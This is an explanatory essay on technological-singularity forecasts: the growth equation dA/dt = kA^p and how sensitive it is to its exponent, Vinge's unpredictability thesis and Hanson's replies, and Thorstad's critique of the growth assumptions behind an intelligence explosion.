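# Whether singularity arguments can predict anything past takeoff, and whether they depend on extreme parameter values

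## The growth model behind singularity forecasts

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, advances so fast that ordinary expectations about the future fail. Forecasts of one usually start from a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress speeds up. If the acceleration sustains itself, the result is called an intelligence explosion. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

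Critics say that singularity forecasts come from a growth model with extreme or unsupported parameter values, and that forecasters treat the result as settled although nobody knows those values. Defenders reply that ordinary values are enough to produce the forecast, and that people can forecast an outcome while remaining uncertain about it. An older view holds that such forecasting is pointless because nobody can know anything useful in advance about a world run by minds far better than ours. Much of the dispute depends on one short equation that contains an exponent.

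### Good's argument

The feedback loop goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

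The argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly describes a process in which the first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work in general, including AI research.

Good's argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long each round of design takes. Suppose that each machine designs a better one, but every improvement is half the size of the one before it. A machine of capability 1 builds one of capability 1.5, which builds one of 1.75, and the sequence goes on forever without reaching 2. Every premise about better machines designing better machines holds, but there is no intelligence explosion. Part of Good's conclusion, that machines leave human intelligence far behind, is close to true by definition once an ultraintelligent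 machine exists. An explosion also requires a premise about the size and speed of the gains. Ord allows for this by using "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to cover loops whose gains quickly fizzle out as well as loops that run away.

### Three claims under one word

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in this field with his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which described a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from researchers and writers in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Good was among those he invited.

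One of the replies came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) he distinguished three things that authors had meant by the word, sometimes the same author on different occasions:

- Verticality: a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

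Bostrom read Vinge as believing all three claims, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of a singularity. It was unclear, for example, whether a singularity would have occurred if development became extremely fast and superhuman AI arrived, but people could still predict a good deal about what followed. Bostrom thought this was a purely verbal question, worth settling only to prevent misunderstanding. He also doubted Unpredictability and regretted that some authors had made it part of the word's meaning.

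The three can occur separately. Bostrom expected that, even without superintelligence, molecular manufacturing would make technological progress very fast by the standards of 1998. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives a simple case of superintelligence without acceleration. Human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below, so the machines eventually pass humans even though their progress never speeds up. Observers might still experience a sudden jump, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

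Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most uses into three groups that match Bostrom's: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He complained that writers conflate these. The practice began early. Good was sure that later machines would be better than the first, yet in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he wrote of their designs, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" These positions are compatible, since someone can be confident about the direction of change without knowing its content.

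The growth model bears on Verticality. It does not cover whether people could understand or anticipate the minds at the top of the curve, and a steep curve is not evidence either way.

### The equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, or for their efficiency, meaning how much useful work they get out of a given amount of computing. The standard model is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A is rising. On the right, k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly that speed depends on the level AI has already reached. (Ord calls this exponent r, a letter that other authors use for a different quantity.) Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if p is 1, about 2.14 times as fast if p is 1.1, and about 1.87 times as fast if p is 0.9.

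Economists use the same form for the growth of technology and derive p from more basic quantities, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A power of A is convenient because one adjustable number covers both slow and fast growth, though other equations could describe the same loop.

Ord notes that recent models have often used A to measure computational efficiency, because measuring intelligence raises very awkward problems. The amount of AI research labour a company can run is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its AI, so any gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce that produces the next gain. Such a model describes a growing quantity of labour of fixed quality. If A rises from 1 to 1,000, the company has the equivalent of a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something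 of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that a model of an actual *intelligence* explosion is still missing.

The behaviour of the equation falls into three regimes.

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. As long as p is above 0, progress still gets faster in absolute terms, and A eventually passes every level. With p at 0.5, A grows roughly as the square of time, and with p at 0 it rises in a straight line.

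When p is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, familiar from compound interest.

When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. The doubling times therefore have a finite sum, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so A becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line.

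### A worked example

Set A at 1 at the start and k at 1 per year, and take three exponents that lie close together.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |

For any p other than 1 the solution, with t in years, is

A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p))

When p is 0.9, this works out as (1 + 0.1t)^10, which grows without limit but is finite at every date. When p is 1.1, it is 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, which goes to infinity as t approaches ten years because the bracket shrinks to zero.

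After one year, the highest value is only about 11 percent above the lowest, and the exponential case is roughly 5 percent from each of the others. Measuring AI capability to within 10 percent would be remarkably good, but it would not be enough to tell whether growth was exponential, slower or faster. By the third year, the values are about 14, 20 and 35, which are easy to tell apart.

Small differences in p also affect doubling times, slightly at first and much more later. The first doubling takes 8.6 months with p at 0.9, 8.3 months with p at 1.0 and 8.0 months with p at 1.1. The tenth doubling, which completes a roughly thousandfold growth, takes about 16, 8.3 and 4.3 months respectively, a nearly fourfold difference between the lowest and highest values of p.

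A p below 1 rules out the vertical line on the graph but still allows a great deal of change. In the row for 0.9, growth is slower than exponential, yet A increases a thousandfold in ten years. Much of that increase comes from k, which sets A's initial growth rate at 100 percent a year.

### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes A would become infinite. He writes that modellers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before the critical date. Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings of "singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Vinge, who took the word partly from mathematics, explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

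Those who agree that the predicted infinity should be discarded disagree about what can still be learned from the forecast. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut argues that when a prediction in physics ends in a division by zero, this shows that new laws or regularities will set in before that point. In his view, the singularity is only a hint that new knowledge is near.

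Ord and Sandberg think the stretch before the breakdown can still be informative. Ord compares it to ordinary exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well, until a limiting factor such as overcrowding bends the curve into an S. The limiting factor was there from the beginning, but its effect was too small to notice. A curve with p above 1 might fail in the same way, and only late. In the worked example with p at 1.1, A passes one million after about seven and a half years and one trillion after about nine years and four months. A ceiling somewhere in the millions would therefore make the model wrong for the last quarter of the decade, after it had described most of a millionfold rise. Ord says that, in general, the model might fit for only a small span of time and yet for a very large range of capabilities.

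Sandberg also reports an opposing argument from economics. Some growth theorists hold that, in a believable account, knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date or start from zero at a finite past date. The first condition rules out every p above 1, and the second rules out every p below 1. In the example with p at 0.9, for instance, A would have been zero exactly ten years before the start. That leaves only p = 1, so the theorists concluded that growth must be exponential.

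Sandberg objects that an abstract model of a complicated process should not have to hold for all time, and the objection seems right. If a requirement lets someone settle the value of p without looking at any research, in AI or elsewhere, it demands too much of the equation. Hut's warning is a strong objection to reading the critical date as the date of an event, but a much weaker one to the claim that growth would be very steep for some time beforehand. If the model fails before the critical date, however, anyone making that claim has to estimate roughly when and at what level it fails, and the equation cannot provide that estimate.

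### Parameters and sensitivity

A parameter is a number that the modeller fixes before running a model. In dA/dt = kA^p, k and p are parameters, and A is a variable whose value the model calculates at each date. The modeller must also supply a starting value for A.

An outcome is sensitive to a parameter if a small change in the parameter produces a large change in the outcome. Sensitivity depends on which outcome is considered and over what period. In the worked example, A after one year is hardly sensitive to p. After five years, A is nearly eighteen times as large with p at 1.1 as with p at 0.9, and after ten years the ratio has no finite value.

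The parameter k affects only how fast growth happens, while p also affects what kind of growth it is. Halving k delays the infinity in the bottom row from ten years to twenty but doesn't prevent it. When p is 0.9, no value of k, however large, produces an infinity.

In an older model, the level of spending affects only when the singularity arrives, over the range tried. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published the model in 1985. In Sandberg's account, it starts when machines reach near-human ability in computer science. Money then buys computing power, the computing power enlarges the effective community of computer scientists, and a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Sandberg calculated the wait until the singularity for three levels of spending, each a tenth of the one before, and got a little under five years, about eleven years and a little over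 twenty-one. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long and does not remove the singularity. Within this model, someone who knew very little about future AI budgets could say something definite about what kind of growth to expect, but would do much worse at predicting the year.

The exponent p needs more care because its range includes a threshold at 1, above which growth reaches infinity in finite time. The change across this threshold is more gradual than the names of the regimes suggest. In the worked example, the infinity arrives after 1/(p − 1) years, which is five years with p at 1.2, twenty with p at 1.05 and a hundred with p at 1.01. With p at 1.01, A is about 37,600 after ten years, compared with 22,026 in the exponential case, and the infinity is still ninety years away. A p slightly above 1 and a p of exactly 1 therefore give much the same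 forecast for the next decade, so a dispute only about whether p exceeds 1 may matter less than it appears.

Such models are useful even if nobody trusts their output. Sandberg values them because they force modellers to state their assumptions explicitly. He suggests that their predictions may matter less than what they show about how changing an assumption affects the outcome.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

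If p is above 1 and the equation holds, A reaches infinity in finite time. This is a conditional mathematical statement, so no discovery about AI could refute it. "AI will go through an intelligence explosion in the 2030s" is an unconditional forecast. To get from the first to the second, a forecaster needs evidence for each of four further claims: that the equation describes AI research tolerably well, that p is above 1, that k is large enough for the growth to come within the decade, and that no shortage, law or deliberate pause interrupts the process.

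An unconditional forecast can still be uncertain. A forecaster who accepts the equation and gives a 40 percent chance to p being above 1 can give a 40 percent chance to runaway growth within the model. That forecast is clearly only as good as the 40 percent estimate. Critics of singularity forecasts suspect that people show that growth runs away if p is above 1, which is easy, and then speak as if p were known to be above 1.

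Good's paper makes both kinds of claim. Its conditional claim, which Good thought beyond question, is that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion if people built one. Its forecast, which Vinge quoted in 1993, is that it was "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. They didn't, which counts against Good's timing but doesn't test the conditional claim.

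## The view that nothing after takeoff can be foreseen

Vinge defended the unpredictability thesis, the view that nothing after takeoff can be foreseen, and Bostrom doubted it. Some writers call it the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole. If it is right, a forecast of the world after superintelligence is worthless even when the growth rates it is based on are correct.

### Vinge's case

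Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA sponsored. It argues that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, because the only test of a new variation is whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can try things out in their heads first, and Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from "the lower animals". They would also set the pace of further progress, including the design of still more intelligent machines.

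Vinge therefore expected old models to fail. Most models of how technology or society changes describe what people do, and people would no longer be making the changes that mattered. As evidence, he cited his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will allow. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond it. But novelists have to imagine characters, motives and daily life, so their trouble is good evidence that nobody can describe such a world in detail. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can forecast a few broad facts about it.

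Faster thinking alone would not make the future unforeseeable. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering strong superhumanity. Ord's labour explosion, in which AI researchers multiply but get no cleverer, is much closer to the weak kind. A forecaster could accept Vinge's point about dogs and still expect to understand what a very large number of human-quality researchers would do.

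Vinge found strong superhumanity hard to describe. He expected such beings to communicate far faster than speech allows, and he wondered what would happen when they could copy and merge pieces of themselves. He thought ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate and unchanging minds. He said he could offer only analogies for events a month or two after the singularity.

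Vinge's best-known analogy is not in the 1993 essay but appears in a passage that Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain to 1997. Twain would understand how the world worked after a day or two of explanation, but the same explanations would leave a goldfish "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that progress after the singularity would put people in the goldfish's position. He put this view most strongly in an interview with the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, who reported in *Singular Visionary* (1995) that Vinge said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

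The goldfish analogy is about understanding, while the thesis is about prediction. Twain could have understood 1997 on arrival, but that doesn't mean he could have predicted it a century earlier. A goldfish that learns when its food arrives can predict something about its owner without understanding people. Even if the world after takeoff baffled us as much as people baffle a goldfish, we might still predict some of it correctly.

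Vinge did not keep to the strong version of this view in his 1993 essay, where he made several claims about the world after takeoff. He forecast that it would have extremely fast networks and still have plenty of uses for automation of about human ability. He was also confident that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool.

### The logical argument

LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and AI, gives this argument for the thesis. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. You aren't one, so you cannot always predict what one would do.

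The argument leaves a step unstated. Someone who knew what the superintelligence would decide in every situation could make the same decisions, and would therefore decide equally well. (The predictions would have to come in time to be of use. A person who needed a century to work out each one would not be much of a superintelligence.)

Anyone who could predict every move a chess champion would make could play just as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. She can still predict some, such as an obvious recapture, and she can be almost certain that the champion will beat her. By the same argument, a human can't predict every act of a superintelligence. The argument doesn't show how many acts people would get wrong or what they could know about the result.

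The argument also applies to any expert and any novice, so it cannot establish the thesis that superintelligence is unpredictable in some special way.

LessWrong describes a similar limit based on goals. If people can predict what a superintelligence will want, they can predict that it will probably get it, even without knowing how. This is easy in chess because everyone knows that the champion is trying to win. If nobody can tell what a superintelligence will try to do, the prediction that it will probably succeed gives almost no information about the world. A defender of the strong thesis must therefore give a reason to think that a superintelligence's goals are unknowable too, and the logical argument does not provide one.

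### The objection to a single ladder of intelligence

Hanson invited 34 people to the 1998 discussion, and 13 sent comments. Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. Vinge noticed that earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind, while this group most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

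Hanson himself objected to the goldfish analogy, which works only if minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand anything much higher up. He thought this ignored what the sciences of mind had learned. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans are capable of it, and once a mind is, what it can understand about another mind should depend mainly on how much it knows about minds in general. Hanson pointed out that some very stupid computer programs could already take in almost anything if people explained it in enough detail.

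Hanson allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts that nobody had yet developed. But he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop such concepts or have them explained, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. He added that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members do. Another contributor to the list, Damien Sullivan, had heard people say that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always had, rather than stop at a wall.

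Hanson's argument about capacity supports the claim that people could eventually understand a good deal. It gives less support to the claim that they could have some of that understanding beforehand, which forecasting requires.

Hal Finney, a regular on the list, thought that prediction could still be possible even if the ladder were real. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he took up the comparison of humans with insects and asked what insects get right about us. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch them. Fleas and roaches live successfully alongside people. These insects don't understand human society, but their instincts act as a rough model of the world that works tolerably well on humans. Lice and fleas are poor examples of foresight because they had a long time to adapt to people. The butterfly is a better example because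 its general rule about large animals also covers humans. Such a rule can still miss many things that matter to an insect, such as insecticide.

### What Vinge conceded

Restating his position, Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it still very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about general cognition.

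His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, but a vast unconscious part would supply it with extraordinarily good intuitions. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, since most of what goes on in their own minds is also unconscious.

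In a message of 7 September (*Singularity*, 1998), Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the weaker wording. He disputed the timing instead, saying that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, whereas Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

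The agreement covered little. In his answer of 16 September (*Singularity*, 1998), Vinge added that his two claims did not specify at all what form the later world would take. Hanson gave up on getting a focused debate and replied that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", a claim that is easy to accept because it excludes so little.

Vinge did not give up the stronger picture for good, either. On 19 September he wrote that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish". Ten years later, in an interview that David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he still placed himself closer to the event horizon view than most people. He added that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride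 that curve" and expected to find it quite clear. Moravec's answer may comfort people who go through the transition, but it doesn't help anyone make a forecast before it starts.

### Whether the thesis ends inquiry

Sandberg complained that the thesis stops people from thinking, because they end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as some religious believers end theirs by citing the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint, said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyze what happens after the singularity, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

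Vinge sided with those who inquire into what happens after takeoff. He enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and considered it "a matter of life and death" that people speculate about them if takeoff was slow. He also ranked scenarios for the transition itself, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very hard (very fast) takeoff first, and second a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

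Sandberg's complaint is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting the thesis, because people who accept it will stop looking for evidence that could overturn it. The complaint does not show that the thesis is false, since a true claim can also discourage research. Vinge supported the thesis only with analogies and an intuition, as he acknowledged. Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen separately objected that people can forecast an outcome without being certain of it.

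### What remains of Vinge's position

Vinge's side still has a good reply to Hanson. A forecast cannot use concepts that nobody has thought of yet, even if people could learn them once someone explained them. Hanson granted that new concepts might be necessary. If progress were also very fast, human groups working at human speed might understand each development only after several more had followed.

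Vinge's remarks about copying and merging also matter for forecasts based on goals. A forecast such as "it will probably get what it wants" assumes a fairly stable agent. If minds can split, combine and rewrite themselves, it may be hard to say which agent's goals to use, or whether they will last. Vinge did not develop this into an argument against forecasting, and it falls well short of showing that goals are unknowable, but it is a more specific reason for doubt than the goldfish comparison.

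These points justify less confidence in forecasts, especially detailed ones, but they don't support the strong thesis that every forecast is worthless. In his 1993 essay, Vinge named human extinction as one possibility and described a golden age with near-immortality as the best that people could ask for. If the strong thesis were true, nobody could call either outcome more likely than the other. A critic who uses it to dismiss predictions of catastrophe therefore has to dismiss predictions of abundance too, and cannot conclude that superintelligence would be safe. Vinge also hoped that people could set the initial conditions so that events turned out less badly, but under the strong thesis they couldn't know which conditions would help.

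## The critique that extreme parameter values produce the forecast

Someone can agree that people could foresee a good deal about a world with superintelligence and still reject forecasts of a fast takeoff because of the numbers behind them. According to this objection, the parameter critique, a forecaster picks values that favour growth: improvements never get harder to find, no scarce input holds up the others, and no ceiling is close enough to matter. The growth equation must produce an explosion with those values, but the forecaster predicts the explosion without saying that it depends on them.

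Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the kind of model critics have in mind. The rate at which machine intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance". Recalcitrance is Bostrom's term for the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Once AI does the work, effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, with p = 1 in the standard equation. Bostrom also considered a case in which doubling a system's intelligence halves recalcitrance, which raises p to 2. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this case doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

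Critics often run four complaints together:

- The values are implausible: evidence suggests that the true ones are less favourable.
- The values are unsupported: they might be right, but nobody has given a good reason to believe them.
- The outcome is too sensitive: a small change in a value that nobody can measure well turns an explosion into ordinary growth.
- The conclusion is overclaimed: the argument establishes that an explosion is possible, and its author writes as if it were certain.

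Each complaint needs its own evidence. A good measurement would settle whether the parameter value is supported, but the forecast could still be too sensitive to the remaining error. Readers can check for overclaiming without knowing anything about AI research, because it is a fault in how people write.

In the abstract of a draft, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "scientifically implausible". In the published abstract, Thorstad calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because it requires only that the existing arguments fail. But Thorstad also writes in the published paper that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and a lack of support alone can't justify that claim.

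Hanson complained about missing support in 1998. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when processors do, and pointed out that even if this were true, nobody could get a date from it without saying how much progress speeds up. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of the singularity and later a leading theorist of AI risk, agreeing that the debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Yudkowsky offered to provide the analysis himself. According to Yudkowsky (1998), in a reply with the same title, Hanson declined because he thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's.

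### Hanson's engineer

Hanson's essay for the same discussion gives a simple example of how much a forecast can depend on one assumption. An engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter. It then works faster, so the next 1 percent takes less time. If each 1 percent gain is as hard as the last, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

Hanson put no numbers on this. Suppose the first 1 percent takes a month, and an engineer who is 1 percent smarter does 1 percent more work in a month.

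| How much harder each 1 percent is than the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | 51 months | 25 months | infinite after 101 months |
| 0.5 percent harder | 59 months | 42 months | infinite after 202 months |
| 1 percent harder | 70 months | 70 months | exponential |
| 2 percent harder | 100 months | 200 months | roughly a straight line |

The top row has the same exponent as Bostrom's explosive case, p = 2. If each further unit of intelligence takes effort inversely proportional to the intelligence already reached, each further percentage increase takes the same effort. The other rows have exponents of 1.5, 1 and 0.

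An explosion therefore doesn't require constant difficulty. The task can keep getting harder, provided that the engineer gets smarter at a faster rate. But the table also supports the complaint about sensitivity, because the second and third rows differ by only half a percentage point, yet only one of them reaches infinity.

Hanson thought real cases of learning looked more like the lower rows. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the gain from further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get more productive with practice, typically at a slowing rate. Average IQ scores rose at a steady pace over the twentieth century. Computers made chip engineers far more capable for decades, yet the pace of Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, did not increase. Hanson attributed this to the engineers' tasks getting harder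 as their tools got better.

Schooling and factory work are weak evidence about AI, since neither students nor factory workers can redesign the brain that does the learning. Chip design is a closer match because each generation of chips helps engineers design the next. But people did much of that work, and their number did not double every two years. Chip design shows that a partial feedback loop can operate for decades without runaway growth, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which machines supply all the labour.

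A decade later Hanson added another case in his debate with Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson argued that tools often help to improve other tools, but that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and only three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to planning one. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights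 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to how directly a team's output improves its own ability. Engelbart's mouse, for example, did not make anyone much better at inventing. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't give a value for how strong the feedback would be in AI.

### Benford's resistive term

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford gave the shortest version of the critique in 1998. "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term," he wrote, adding that there are always such terms. A resistive term is a quantity subtracted from the growth rate in an equation, as friction reduces acceleration.

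Whether resistance prevents A from becoming infinite depends on how fast the resistance grows with A. In the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. If we subtract a resistance of cA³, where c is a small positive number, A levels off at 1/c. If the resistance is only cA, with c below 1, A still reaches infinity, but later. Even resistance strong enough to prevent the infinity may leave most of the growth, since with cA³ and c at one millionth, A levels off at a million.

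Benford was thinking of physical problems: nothing works perfectly, power and support fail, and any small group that pulled ahead would still have to protect its supplies from an outraged majority. Nielsen answered that a superintelligence might get around such obstacles, and that interruptions might only be temporary. Vinge expected superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure soon and no longer depend on everyone else. None of them estimated how large the resistance would be, so we can't tell from Benford's remark whether growth would stop at twice the human level or at a million times that level.

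### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the singularity hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense as a quantity and that AI may come near the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt that accelerating growth would continue for that long.

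Good ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Thorstad argues that AI researchers can't escape this, because the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it.

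A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the paper, replied that research effort can grow faster than difficulty, in which case progress accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last. Hanson's engineer, in the second row of the table, is an example. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include falling research productivity.

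In his semiconductor figures, hardware capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplies it about three-million-fold, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. If machines had done the research, and their useful effort had grown only as the fifth root of capacity, it would still have kept pace with that eighteenfold rise. So the rise counts strongly against an explosion only if more hardware adds very little to research.

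Thorstad argues that growth in computing power adds little to intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly. Leading circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Vinge had imagined a similar obstacle in 1998, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He did not claim it was true, but he thought it the most likely reason a singularity might never come.

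This is the most important of the five arguments because the one about ideas depends on it. It is also the argument most affected by the choice of measure. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. If a player's rating rises linearly, the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. In 2024, Thorstad invited advocates to supply other measures that showed consistent exponential gains, and said nobody had yet supplied a plausible one.

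Defenders can also count research labour instead of treating intelligence as a quantity, as in Ord's labour explosion. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, takes this approach in reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. When they announced the paper, a critic objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not double the quality of its answers. One author replied that copies of an automated researcher would work on different tasks in parallel, and imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Each copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science needs disagreement between people with different backgrounds.

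Both have a point. Parallel copies can run many experiments at once, but a thousand of them won't have a thousand times as many good ideas. This is a reason to expect research effort to grow more slowly than the number of copies, and so to use a lower p. A lower p would rule out an explosion only if it were low enough, and the Ava example doesn't show whether it is. Measurements of returns in AI software are more direct evidence than data on chips, but they have wide margins of error.

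Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks starts from a rule about computer programs. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the program can become at most ten times faster. AI research likewise has many parts, including mining, factory construction and power generation, and one slow part can slow the whole process. Max More similarly argued in 1998 that AI systems that thought very fast would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

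The argument supports a limit on speed better than it supports Thorstad's summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. If a bottleneck limited the speedup to tenfold, researchers could still make ten years of progress in one. They can also sometimes change the process to use less of what is scarce. A laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. How far such substitution can go is an empirical question, and Thorstad is right that a forecaster who assumes an explosion must also assume that substitution can go a long way.

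Nobody disputes in principle that every path to better AI will eventually meet physical limits. Thorstad notes that engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across. But the existence of such limits doesn't settle whether AI will meet them before or after it has far surpassed people. Limits on transistors also apply less directly to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms while hardware stays fixed. Algorithms have limits too, and Thorstad suggests that some may already be close to the best achievable, but he doesn't estimate how close.

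### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's remaining argument is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict sustained accelerating growth. He calls their claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. He concludes that it needs extraordinary evidence, and that people should give it little credence until advocates provide some.

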